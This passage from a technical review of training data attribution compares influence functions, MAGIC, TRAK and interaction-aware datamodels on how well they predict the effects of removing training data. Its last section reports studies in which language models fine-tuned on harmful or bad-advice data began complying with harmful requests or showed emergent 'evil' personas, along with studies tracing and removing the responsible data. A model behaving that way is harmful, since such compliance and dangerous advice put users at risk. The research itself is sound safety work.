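| MNIST digits | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Clothing images | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The scores were the same in both columns, so a missing control run had caused much of the apparent failure. The comparison still uses a warm start, so it doesn't show that the scores predict the results of retraining from scratch.

### How training carries an example's effect forward

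To get the derivative of a model that training never brought to a minimum, we have to follow the training steps. Suppose each step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −η times the weighted sum of the gradients. Let Jₜ be the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to example k's weight. Differentiating the update gives

Jₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Jₜ − ηgₖ(θₜ).

The last term is the change that example k directly causes at this step. The first term carries forward the changes example k caused at earlier steps, shrinking or stretching them according to the curvature Hₜ. If the gradient and curvature stayed constant and the curvature were positive in every direction, these changes would form a geometric series that adds up to −H⁻¹gₖ, the influence function.

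In nearly flat directions, training ends before the series converges. With a step size of 0.01, 1,000 steps and a curvature of 0.001, a constant unit gradient produces a total shift of about 10, while the undamped influence function predicts 1,000. Damping of 0.1, or 1/(step size × number of steps), lowers the prediction to 9.9. Damping can therefore make a score more realistic for a short training run, although no single value suits every direction when gradients and curvature change.

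Where the curvature is negative, each training step enlarges the differences left by earlier steps, so two runs that differ in one example drift apart. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa et al., 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence functions and identifies this divergence as the only problem that clearly limits prediction. In experiments with BERT and ResNet models, the scores' predictive power fades as training continues, even when all the randomness is fixed. The paper recommends using the scores to correct a wrong prediction by taking a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples.

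The fading can be fast. The derivative predicts the part of the gap between two runs that is proportional to the change in the data. The leading error grows as the square of the gap, so the relative error grows in proportion to the gap. If the relative error is 0.1% and the gap doubles every 100 steps, the error is as large as the prediction after about 1,000 steps. Even removing one example can trigger this form of nonlinearity, and how quickly it appears depends on the training recipe.

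### Differentiating the whole training run

MAGIC computes the derivative through every training step, so it doesn't need the parameters to be at a minimum and doesn't use an inverse Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom compute this derivative with REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY starts with the gradient of the behavior measure at the final parameters and works backward. At each step, it reloads that step's parameters and batch, records how each example's weight affected the outcome through that step, and passes the gradient to the previous step. It recomputes some intermediate states to avoid storing them all.

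MAGIC still produces a linear score with one number per example, so whatever accuracy it achieves is possible without modeling curvature or interactions in the data weights. This makes it a direct test of whether nonlinearity explains the failures.

With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had these linear datamodeling scores (LDS):

| Model and training | MAGIC | Best earlier method tested |
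|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 0.97 | no better than guessing |

The ResNet run has 600 steps, and a 1% removal takes out 500 images. Squaring the correlations gives a rough share of the variation in the ranks that each method explains, about 92% for MAGIC and 6% for the earlier method. Nonlinearity can therefore account for no more than about 8% of that variation at this removal size. Accuracy declines as the share removed grows toward 20%, because the same derivative is being used too far from the full dataset.

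Some of the remaining difference between MAGIC and the earlier methods comes from what they predict, rather than from inaccurate computation. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the data order, and predict the outcome for one specific model. Earlier methods mostly try to predict the average over training runs, which differs from the outcome of a single run because of run-to-run noise. EK-FAC's LDS on GPT-2 was higher in the test by Vary and colleagues, who averaged over several models, than in the one by Quirke and colleagues. The two tests also differed in other details, so the change of target may explain only part of the improvement.

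MAGIC also needs smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. For its language models, the paper adds a small constant inside a square root in the optimizer Adam, which keeps the derivatives from blowing up. Another workaround is to start attribution after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the effects of the earliest data. According to the documentation for Bergson, the attribution library, MAGIC requires smoothness, which also seems to help ordinary influence functions.

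These requirements make the results compatible with those of Schioppa and colleagues. A linear prediction can stay accurate for a whole run if the training recipe keeps nearby runs from diverging quickly. The high LDS does not show that an exact derivative would work for an arbitrary recipe.

Each behavior measure needs a separate calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, one calculation took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Explaining 1,000 test losses separately would take at least 3,000 times the compute of one training run. An average over 1,000 prompts is a single measure, so it needs only one calculation if the average is smooth.

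### Cheaper approximations of the derivative

SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, takes less computation than following every training step. It divides training into a few segments and treats the distributions of gradients and Hessians as fixed within each one. The long product over steps then reduces to a few terms that use averages for each segment. When training has fully minimized a fixed loss, the result is approximately an influence function. SOURCE can also account for unfinished training or for separate stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

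In the GPT-2 comparison by Quirke and colleagues, SOURCE did better than EK-FAC but far worse than MAGIC. All three methods give linear scores, so failing to model interactions can't explain these differences. SOURCE recovered some of the missing accuracy by following the training run in segments, but its averages evidently left out a lot of information about the individual run.

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian in another way. Instead of one trained model, they consider a probability distribution over parameters, with density proportional to exp(−total loss). Differentiating the average of the behavior measure f over this distribution gives

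d(average of f)/dwₖ = −Cov(f, ℓₖ).

An example is influential if its loss tends to rise and fall with the behavior measure as the parameters vary. One can estimate this covariance by sampling parameters near the trained model. For the 100 numbers, the covariance gives exactly the ordinary influence function. In a network, it can also reflect the shape of the loss beyond its curvature at one point. But it is still a derivative with respect to data weights, so adding the scores within a group ignores interactions between examples. It also describes the sampled models, which may differ from those that ordinary training produces.

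### The wrong curvature in TRAK

"Linearization" can refer to two different approximations. An influence function linearizes the effect of the data weights. TRAK also linearizes the network itself, which replaces the true Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian. This keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs but discards the curvature of the network. When the two Hessians differ, even TRAK's derivative for a tiny change in a data weight is wrong.

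*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* proves that, for models with fewer parameters than examples, the error from linearizing the network can be as large as the true effect. In a simulation with 200 parameters, linearized effects were typically 1.6 to 1.8 times too large for test points identical to a training example. For unrelated test points, the largest effects were inflated by a similar factor, so the two cases remained almost as easy to tell apart.

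The PBRF results are compatible with a large error from linearizing the network, even though linearization error was close to zero in most of those networks. At the trained parameters, the curvature of the Bregman divergences is exactly the Gauss–Newton Hessian, so an influence function that uses this Hessian matches the PBRF's curvature. This Hessian omits the curvature of the network itself, which the chain includes in the non-convergence gap instead of the linearization error.

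Compressing the gradients does more harm. The analysis divided the weak end of the related cases (their 5th percentile) by the strong end of the unrelated ones (their 95th percentile), so a ratio above 1 means the two groups are mostly separate.

| Calculation | Related 5th percentile ÷ unrelated 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| True removal effects | 1.66 |
| Linearized network | 1.49 |
| Linearized, with an approximate deletion formula | 1.49 |
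| Gradients compressed to 75% of their length | 1.42 |
| Compressed to 50% | 1.11 |
| Compressed to 25% | 0.89 |
| Compressed to 10% | 0.42 |

If compression keeps k of d numbers, related scores shrink in proportion to k/d, but unrelated scores shrink only in proportion to √(k/d). Keeping a quarter of the numbers cuts related scores to about a quarter of their size and unrelated scores to about half. Even before compression, TRAK does not preserve exact rankings. The theorems do not fully cover networks with more parameters than examples, although experiments on CIFAR-10 had similar results.

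### Failures in language models

Influence estimates are harder to check in language models because repeated retraining takes so much compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* scaled the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found its estimates competitive with those of slower iterative methods. That comparison tests whether the shortcut for the inverse Hessian is adequate, but it doesn't measure the larger differences between influence estimates and the results of retraining.

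Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, answer their title mostly in the negative. In the test closest to a safety audit, they fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on mixtures of 20 harmful examples and varying numbers of benign ones. They then gave the model new harmful prompts and checked whether the top-ranked training example for each response was one of the harmful 20. These are the results for Llama-2:

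| Method | 20 benign examples | 60 benign | 230 benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| Dot product of gradients | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| Influence function (DataInf) | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of internal activations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

With 230 benign examples, two of the gradient-based methods did far worse than chance. Random errors would have brought them down only to about 8%, so some benign examples must have received high scores for almost every prompt. Activation similarity nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but was less good at finding all of them. In the largest mixture, its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples for Llama-2 and 16% for Mistral.

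The harmful examples mattered as a group, since Llama-2 complied with 90% of held-out harmful requests after fine-tuning on a mixture that included them, and with less than 1% after fine-tuning on benign examples alone. But this does not establish the effect of removing each one. If the 20 harmful examples are redundant, deleting any one may change little, so a low attribution score for each could be correct. Finding examples on the same topic is also an easier task for a similarity measure, which does not predict the effects of retraining. The experiment shows that these attribution scores are poor at finding harmful data in a mixture, but it is weaker evidence that they mispredict the effects of removing examples.

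Li and colleagues give three causes: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a definition based on changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behavior. The first two match problems that appear in smaller networks. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is less convincing for scores that multiply the parameter shift by the gradient of a behavior measure, because shifts that leave the measure unchanged don't affect such a score. It does apply when the measure tracks the behavior poorly. For instance, the loss on one harmful response may change because the model words its answer differently, even though it is no less likely to help.

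### How much of the failure is nonlinearity?

Whether nonlinearity causes the failures depends mainly on how much data the experiment removes. When it removes a single example, nonlinearity is probably a minor cause in most of the networks researchers have tested. Differences between the score and the retraining procedure explain more of the failures, and run-to-run noise makes the comparison less reliable. The main exception is training in which small differences grow quickly, because removing even one example can then change the model too much for the derivative to predict the effect accurately.

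For random removals of about 1% of the training data, the MAGIC results indicate that earlier methods fail mainly because of how they calculate the derivative and which model they try to predict. No experiment has cleanly separated these two causes. Using the same seeds for the scores and the retraining runs would help, as would testing each method on both a single fixed model and an average over many models.

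Nonlinearity becomes important for larger removals, where MAGIC loses accuracy even though its derivative is exact. It may also matter when only 1% of the training data is removed, if the removed documents are all on one topic. Ilyas and Engstrom removed only random examples, so their results can't rule this out. Deleting whole topics and comparing the results with MAGIC's predictions would test it directly. If MAGIC were accurate for random removals but not for topics of the same size, nonlinearity would be the likely cause. Correcting for interactions might then help, but a correction that relies on a poor approximation of the Hessian will inherit the approximation's errors.

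## How much do interaction-aware methods improve predictions?

To improve additive attribution, some researchers correct the derivative at the trained model, which adds little computation. Others retrain on many subsets of the data and fit a datamodel that can represent interactions. Both approaches have produced large improvements, but mostly on groups or tasks that the researchers built to contain strong interactions.

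### Rescaling each example's score

Rubinstein and Hopkins correct each example's score for its own leverage. An ordinary influence function predicts that deleting example i shifts the parameters by H⁻¹gᵢ, where H is the Hessian of all the data. Their rescaled influence function removes the example's own curvature Hᵢ first:

(H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ.

In logistic regression this equals the ordinary shift divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, so it takes almost no extra computation. The prediction for a group is still the sum of its members' scores, and an analyst can sort those scores to search for influential groups.

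On the logistic regressions where ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects, the rescaled predictions were close to the true effects in nearly every case, for removals of up to 5% of the data. Rescaling also helps with poisoned data. Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabeled test images, such as a car labeled as a truck, to a training set and predicted how removing each one would change the model's output for that image. Influence functions tended to understate the change, and the rescaled predictions were much closer.

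The rescaling corrects each example's own effect but not its interactions with others. If ten points in a linear regression each have leverage 0.5 and no cross-leverage, the effect of removing them all is twice the sum of their linear scores, and dividing each score by 1 − 0.5 gives exactly that. For ten identical points with leverage 0.05 each, the true effect is also twice the sum, but rescaling raises the prediction by only 5%.

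Their accuracy theorem has the same limitation. It bounds the gap between the rescaled prediction and a full Newton step for the group, and the bound grows with the square of the group's size and with the overlap between examples. The theorem also applies only to groups below a certain size. For the earlier four-point regression, which has two identical influential points, that limit is 0.75 of an example, so the theorem covers no removals. Examples in high-dimensional data usually overlap little, which helps explain the good results, but near copies overlap almost completely.

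### Expanding the behavior measure to second order

Heo and colleagues leave the predicted parameter shift alone and improve the next step, which turns that shift into a change in behavior. Let u be the sum of the predicted shifts uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ over a group. A second-order Taylor expansion of the behavior measure f gives

f(θ + u) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f · u + ½ u · Fu,

where F is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first term is the usual sum of scores. Writing u as a sum over the members splits the second term into

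½ Σ uᵢ · Fuᵢ + Σ uᵢ · Fuⱼ,

where the first sum runs over single members and the second over pairs. A pair contributes a positive amount if the two shifts change f in similar ways. There is no need to compute every pair, because one multiplication of F by the total shift u gives the whole correction.

The correction grows quickly with group size. Suppose each of several near copies has a linear score of 0.01 and uᵢ · Fuⱼ is 0.0002 for any two of them. For one copy, the correction is 0.0001, or 1% of the linear score. For 100 copies, the linear scores add up to 1, and the correction is also 1.

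Basu, You and Feizi had earlier expanded the trained parameters to second order instead, and used only the slope of f. Two examples from earlier sections show how the methods differ. The first removes both identical points from the four-point regression and measures the slope. The second removes 50 of 100 numbers, chosen so that the mean of the removed numbers is d above the overall mean, and measures the squared distance between the new average and the original one.

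| Method | Change in slope | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | −0.80 | 0 |
| Rescaled influence functions | −1.33 | 0 |
| Second-order parameters | −1.44 | 0 |
| Second-order behavior measure | −0.80 | 0.25d² |
| True effect | −4.00 | d² |

Each correction improves predictions only where the kind of curvature it accounts for matters. These removals are too large for a second-order expansion to approximate well, so none of the corrections comes close to the true effect.

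### Results on groups of similar examples

Heo and colleagues tested their estimator on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they formed 50 groups, each containing a random training example and the examples on which the model gave the most similar outputs. Most groups had 400 examples, and those from a small concrete-strength dataset had 100. They then retrained the model without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

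The rank correlation between summed influence functions and the true effects ranged from strong on digits to near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67. With 50 groups, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.14 in either direction, so the largest gain is too large to be due to chance. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

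In the same tests, adding Basu, You and Feizi's parameter correction to Heo's estimator gave unstable results, either making almost no difference or lowering the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues think this happens because, as discussed earlier, a network's parameters may not change smoothly with the data weights. Expanding the behavior measure avoids this problem, because the measure does change smoothly with the parameters.

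The choice of measure probably contributed to the gains. Average test loss resembles the training loss, which is already near a minimum after training, so its slope is small and so is the linear term. The gain could be much smaller for a measure with a steep slope and little curvature, such as the log-odds of one harmful answer. The groups were also chosen to be hard for additive methods. The test compared only rankings, so it provides no evidence that the predicted sizes are right.

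### Choosing fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B

The same expansion can guide the choice of data to add. Because the interaction term keeps its sign when data are added, a candidate that resembles examples already chosen gets a worse score. Heo and colleagues used this score to select 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions, one example at a time. They made a separate selection for each of seven target tasks, including the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each selection.

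| How the examples were chosen | GSM8K score | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.75 | 63.00 |
| Highest additive influence scores | 19.35 | 57.31 |
| Influence scores with interaction term | 52.69 | 66.85 |
| Similar internal activations (RDS+) | 58.44 | 61.09 |
| Similar text embeddings (NV-Embed) | 57.97 | 61.82 |

On GSM8K, choosing the examples with the highest additive scores worked much worse than choosing at random. A smaller experiment on digit images suggests a reason, since the top-scoring images there came from only a few of the ten digits when the budget was small. Adding the interaction term prevented this, and for Llama it gave the best results on five of the seven tasks. On GSM8K, though, both similarity methods beat it.

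This is good evidence that ignoring redundancy can ruin a selection, but weaker evidence about prediction, because nobody compared the predicted effect of a selected set with its actual effect. A simple rule that forced the selection to be diverse might also have closed much of the gap, but the experiment did not include one.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* handles redundancy without expanding a loss. It scores a group by how much more uncertain a statistical approximation of the network becomes about an answer when the group is removed. Suppose two identical examples each give a noisy measurement of the answer, with noise variance one-tenth of the initial variance. Removing either one loses 0.32 units of information, but removing both loses 1.52, more than twice the sum of the two individual losses. The score depends on the examples' inputs and not their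 labels, and it has no sign, so it can't separate documents that make a harmful answer more likely from those that make it less likely.

### Kernel surrogates

Nonlinear datamodels learn interactions from retraining results instead of deriving them at one trained model. The kernel surrogate of Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis of linear datamodels an earlier section covered, predicts the result for a new training set by comparing it with the sets already tried. If two sets differ in m groups, their similarity is

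exp(−γm),

where γ controls how quickly similarity fades. The prediction is a weighted sum of the new set's similarities to all the observed sets. A regression chooses the weights to match the observed results, with a penalty that keeps the fitted function smooth. The model needs no list of interactions, and with enough runs it can represent any pattern, including XOR.

In three tests that varied the training data, the kernel surrogate's predictions had a moderately higher rank correlation with actual results on random subsets than a linear datamodel's. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.30 for a transformer learning modular addition, from 0.44 to 0.52 for a quadratic version of the task, and from 0.76 to 0.80 for simulated robot tasks. On modular addition, the kernel surrogate's results had a standard deviation of 0.12 across five runs, as large as the improvement. Zhang and colleagues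 also report gains on prompts, where the "training" examples are demonstrations that the model reads without changing its parameters.

Fitting the surrogate to estimated results avoids hundreds of retraining runs. The estimates come from linearizing the network around its starting parameters and solving, for each subset, a regression that uses the network's gradients as inputs. The average error of the linearized output was between 0.4% and 2.4% in four settings. These are percentages of the whole output, and removing one small group may change the output by less than that. Although the surrogate is nonlinear in the choice of data, it is still subject to any error from treating the network as linear in its parameters.

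### Why a long chain of facts can have a simple formula

A polynomial datamodel becomes unwieldy when many groups interact. Twenty-four groups form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, and a polynomial with every term of up to six groups has 190,051 coefficients. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* avoids most of these coefficients by assuming that the results follow a small number of multiplicative patterns.

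Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has learned four facts, each taught by a different group. Let zᵢ be 1 if group i is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. The result is

z₁z₂z₃z₄,

which is 1 only when all four groups are present. Its interaction degree, the largest number of groups in any one term, is four. A model limited to pairs cannot represent it. But the formula is a single product with one factor per group, and a chain of eight facts would still be a single product.

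A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions. Here it has one dimension per group, each with two options, "in" and "out", so the table for 24 groups has about 17 million entries. The tensor rank is the smallest number of products that add up to the table, where each product has one factor of the form α + βzᵢ per group. A chain of required facts therefore has a high interaction degree but a rank of one. If there are several questions, each with its own list of required groups, the rank is at most the number of questions, however long the lists are.

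Redundancy also has a compact form. If any of three groups can teach a fact, the model learns it when

1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)

equals 1. That is two products, one of them a constant. A question that needs two such facts has degree six, and multiplying out the two expressions gives four products. Four products for 24 groups take 192 numbers.

The paper fits two versions. The first, called CP, is the sum of products just described. The second, a tensor train, gives each group two small matrices, one for "in" and one for "out", and multiplies the chosen matrices in a fixed order. For the question with two redundant facts, 2 × 2 matrices are enough if groups that teach the same fact are next to each other. Otherwise, the matrices may need to be larger.

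### Twenty-four groups of arithmetic data

The main test uses the chains of arithmetic steps described earlier, with 24 groups of training data. Each type of question depends on two steps, and three interchangeable groups teach each step. The researchers trained a small transformer on each of up to 1,024 random subsets, including each group with probability ½, and fitted every datamodel to the same results. They then tested how well each datamodel predicted the results for 256 new random subsets and the effect of removing from the full data all three groups that teach a step. For the new subsets, an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Errors for the removals are in units of log-probability.

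| Datamodel fitted to 1,024 runs | Error on random subsets | Error on joint removals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.918 | 3.70 |
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Degree 2 (pairs) | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Degree 3 (pairs and triples) | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Degree 3, few terms | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor, sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The tensor models had much lower errors on random subsets than the other models in the table. With 512 runs, their errors were 0.148 and 0.188, lower than any other model achieved with 1,024 runs. The tensor train also had the lowest error on joint removals, about half that of the linear datamodel.

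Some of this advantage came from the researchers knowing which groups taught which step. They based one of the two orderings they tried for the tensor train on that knowledge, which an auditor sorting through web pages would not have. Low rank alone is also not enough to beat the linear datamodel. A third tensor format, with groups arranged in a tree, did worse on random subsets, with an error of 0.766.

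### A better average fit with worse removal estimates

Both degree-3 models predicted random subsets much better than the linear datamodel did, but they predicted joint removals worse than both the linear datamodel and the baseline that used only the number of groups present. Increasing the number of runs from 256 to 1,024 reduced the error of the degree-3 model with few terms from 0.86 to 0.27 on random subsets but raised it from 3.8 to 6.3 on joint removals.

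Part of the explanation is that average fit and removal effects weight the same terms differently. For the idealized version of this task described earlier, we can calculate exactly what the best polynomial of each degree would predict if it had unlimited runs at p = ½:

| Terms allowed | Variance explained | Predicted effect of removing one step's three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single groups | 40% | −0.66 |
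| Up to pairs | 81% | −0.94 |
| Up to triples | 97% | −0.88 |
| All | 100% | −1.00 |

Adding triples improves the average fit a lot but makes the removal estimate slightly worse. This can happen because the average fit weights every possible training set equally, while the removal effect depends on only two of them.

In this idealized case, however, the degree-3 model still predicts the effect of the joint removal better than the linear one does. The real degree-3 models did not, probably because they had to extrapolate, although the paper does not test this. A random subset contains about 12 of the 24 groups, whereas the joint removal compares all 24 groups with a set of 21. The chance that any of 1,024 random subsets contains 21 or more groups is only about 13%, and the researchers deliberately kept the full set out of the fitting data.

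A polynomial has much more room to go wrong out there. To predict the effect of removing three groups, the linear datamodel adds up three coefficients. The full degree-3 model adds up 763, one for every term that includes at least one of the three groups. It has 2,325 coefficients in all and about 820 runs to estimate them from, after setting some aside for validation. Errors that cancel among the terms active in a typical half-full training set need not cancel when nearly every group is present. The version with few terms has fewer errors to add up, but each coefficient it keeps may be standing in for terms it dropped. (Every model in the comparison, including the linear one, also had a cubic curve for the number of groups present, and extrapolating that curve may have added to the errors.)

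Another result from the same task fits this explanation. The researchers used each datamodel to pick the best training set of only three groups. At 1,024 runs, both degree-3 models picked a set that taught the required steps for all ten types of question, while the tensor train's set did so for eight. Only seven terms are active in a set of three groups, so errors have little chance to accumulate. The most accurate model for one kind of prediction can therefore be a poor choice for another.

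The fitting runs should therefore resemble the intended removals, as advised earlier for the held-out runs, and could include the full set and a few joint removals. The degree-3 model with few terms had a lower average error on random halves of the data than the linear and pairwise models, so choosing a model by that error could have led to the worst removal estimates in the table.

### Smaller gains on ordinary fine-tuning

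The Sport–Music test from the same paper uses a real language model, Qwen2-7B. It has ten optional groups of four documents, arranged in five pairs of a sport and a kind of music. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 88 combinations of these groups and measured how much of the variance each datamodel explained on held-out combinations. The linear datamodel explained 0.579 of the variance, a single tensor model explained 0.668, and an average of several tensor models with different ranks explained 0.734.

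Those figures are encouraging but not very precise. Standard deviations across 15 ways of splitting the same runs were between 0.05 and 0.11, and fitting the tensor model from eight starting points and keeping the best gave only 0.616. Adding terms for the five sport–music pairs to the linear datamodel did not help (0.556), so the tensor model's advantage does not come simply from the pairs the task was built around.

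On AG News, a standard set of news articles, the gains were small and mixed. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on all 256 combinations of eight groups, then checked how well each datamodel recovered the groups' average effects from 128 of those combinations. The median relative error was 0.163 for the tensor train, 0.170 for the linear datamodel and 0.201 for the datamodel with pairs. A method designed specifically to estimate Shapley values had an error of 0.123 on them, against 0.329 for the tensor train. Over all the budgets tested, polynomial and kernel models did better than tensor models.

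A second test on AG News gave the opposite impression. With a simple word-count classifier and ten groups, the linear datamodel had an error of 0.522 from 128 runs and the tensor train had 0.041. The grouping probably explains much of the gap. The researchers divided each of the four news categories into two or three groups, so training on a random half of the groups leaves out at least one category 57% of the time. The groups within a category are redundant, so this design builds in strong interactions. Mixing the categories within each group would have removed most of these interactions.

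The amount of interaction can also change during training. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on every combination of eight groups of arithmetic problems, sorted by length. Interactions accounted for up to 66% of the variance partway through training but about 22% at the end. Two halves of the longest problems were complementary while the model was learning to solve them and redundant afterward. A datamodel fitted to an early checkpoint would therefore give the wrong sign for that interaction in the finished model.

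### What the extra accuracy costs

Corrections to the derivative require little enough computation to be used routinely. In the Llama experiment, the gradients took 22 GPU-hours and a preliminary fine-tuning run took 9, with or without the interaction term. Using the term to choose examples added about 50 seconds per task. But errors in the inverse Hessian matter more when the interaction term is included, because the term depends on the square of the predicted shifts and so becomes four times too large if they are twice too large.

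Nonlinear datamodels need many more training runs. At an hour per run, 1,024 runs take about 43 days on one machine. Someone also has to choose the groups first, and that choice limits which interactions the model can detect, as it does for Sobol indices and Morris screening.

When the analyst knows which joint removals matter, retraining without those groups takes less compute and is more reliable than fitting a datamodel. In the 24-group task, measuring all 20 joint removals directly took 21 training runs per seed, including one on the full data. The best datamodel used 1,024 runs and still made substantial errors. Fitting a datamodel makes sense when there are too many possible removals to test, or when the analyst doesn't yet know which groups to suspect.

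## What happens when the data blamed for an unsafe behavior is removed?

Several teams have removed the training data that attribution methods identified as causing an unsafe behavior in a language model and retrained the model without it. Some removals cut the behavior by more than half, and others did no better than removing data at random. Much of the difference probably depends on how the cause is spread across the data.

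Suppose a behavior measure rises from 0 to 1 when a model trains on 1,000 documents. If 50 of them add 0.02 each and the rest add nothing, the cause is concentrated. If all 1,000 add 0.001 each, the cause is diffuse. If any 50 of them are enough to produce the whole behavior, the documents are redundant. The table shows how much of the behavior disappears when documents are removed, assuming a perfect ranking.

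| Cause | Remove the top-ranked 100 | Remove a random 100 | Remove a random 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Diffuse | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Redundant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a targeted filter fails, the cause could be diffuse or redundant, or the ranking could be bad. Of these three explanations, only redundancy involves interaction. Removing most of the data at random helps to distinguish between them.

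### Harmful requests in OLMo 2's preference data

The clearest success comes from OLMo 2, an open language model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. One stage of its training, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests it had refused before, but only when the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

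Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced this change to particular training pairs without using influence functions. The method takes 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterward, and averages the difference in internal activations between the refusal and the compliant response. It then computes the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranks the pairs by how closely their differences align with that average. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused.

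The researchers changed the data, repeated DPO, and tested the new model on 120 harmful requests from real users:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing 8% of the pairs eliminated most of the behavior, so the cause was fairly concentrated. The 84% figure is weaker evidence of concentration, because dropping four of the 20 source models would remove about 37% of the pairs if the models appeared equally often.

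A gradient-based method and a language model that rated toxicity both worked better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed, but worse when 30,000 were removed. The probe also cost less, at about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model's ratings.

Swapping labels had less additional effect than a linear score would predict. At the start of DPO, swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient, so the predicted effect is about twice that of deleting the pair. Deletion cut harmful compliance by 63%, so the predicted cut from swapping is about 126%, but harmful compliance can't fall by more than 100%. Some nonlinearity is therefore unavoidable, whether or not particular pairs interact.

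Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on two other preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, also made models more likely to comply with certain harmful requests. Ai2, which develops OLMo, says researchers used their access to the individual preference pairs to find examples associated with this increase and test targeted changes.

### Emergent misalignment from bad advice

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained on bad career advice may start to give dangerous medical advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) describe a leading explanation, which is that fine-tuning amplifies representations of misaligned characters learned in pretraining. They traced these representations to web documents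 about villains and domination, but did not retrain the model without those documents. OpenAI also describes the effect as strengthening a misaligned persona, and found that further training on correct information can move the model back toward helpful behavior.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applied influence functions to how strongly the model's activations pointed in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil", rather than to the loss on a particular harmful answer. This was meant to avoid high scores for documents that merely share words with the test answer.

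Researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code, and mathematical mistakes, respectively. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every case, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that only compares each document's activations with the trait direction was 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

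Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model much more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With the insecure code, a model trained on the full mixture scored near 1 out of 100, while one trained on a subset chosen by influence scored about ten times higher. An additive account can explain this, because the benign half of the mixture may lower the score.

Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised a measure of ability from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5% of conversations that the fast method rated safest gave the same ability and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to training on less data, since the score tended to rise with the amount of training.

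Removing data had a much smaller effect when all the training data was bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They used EK-FAC influence scores to identify the most and least influential examples. For each way of filtering the data, they retrained with 12 combinations of seed and data order. They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model judge the answers.

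| Training data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Random 95% | about 45%, or slightly more |

These results show saturation. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 5% of the model's answers were misaligned, so the full dataset added at least 40 percentage points. If the effects of separate fifths of the data added up, removing a random fifth would lower the rate by about 8 points on average, and removing a random 95% would leave only about 2 of the 40 points. In fact, both removals left the rate almost unchanged. Removing all the data has a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each fifth, so the parts of the data interact by definition.

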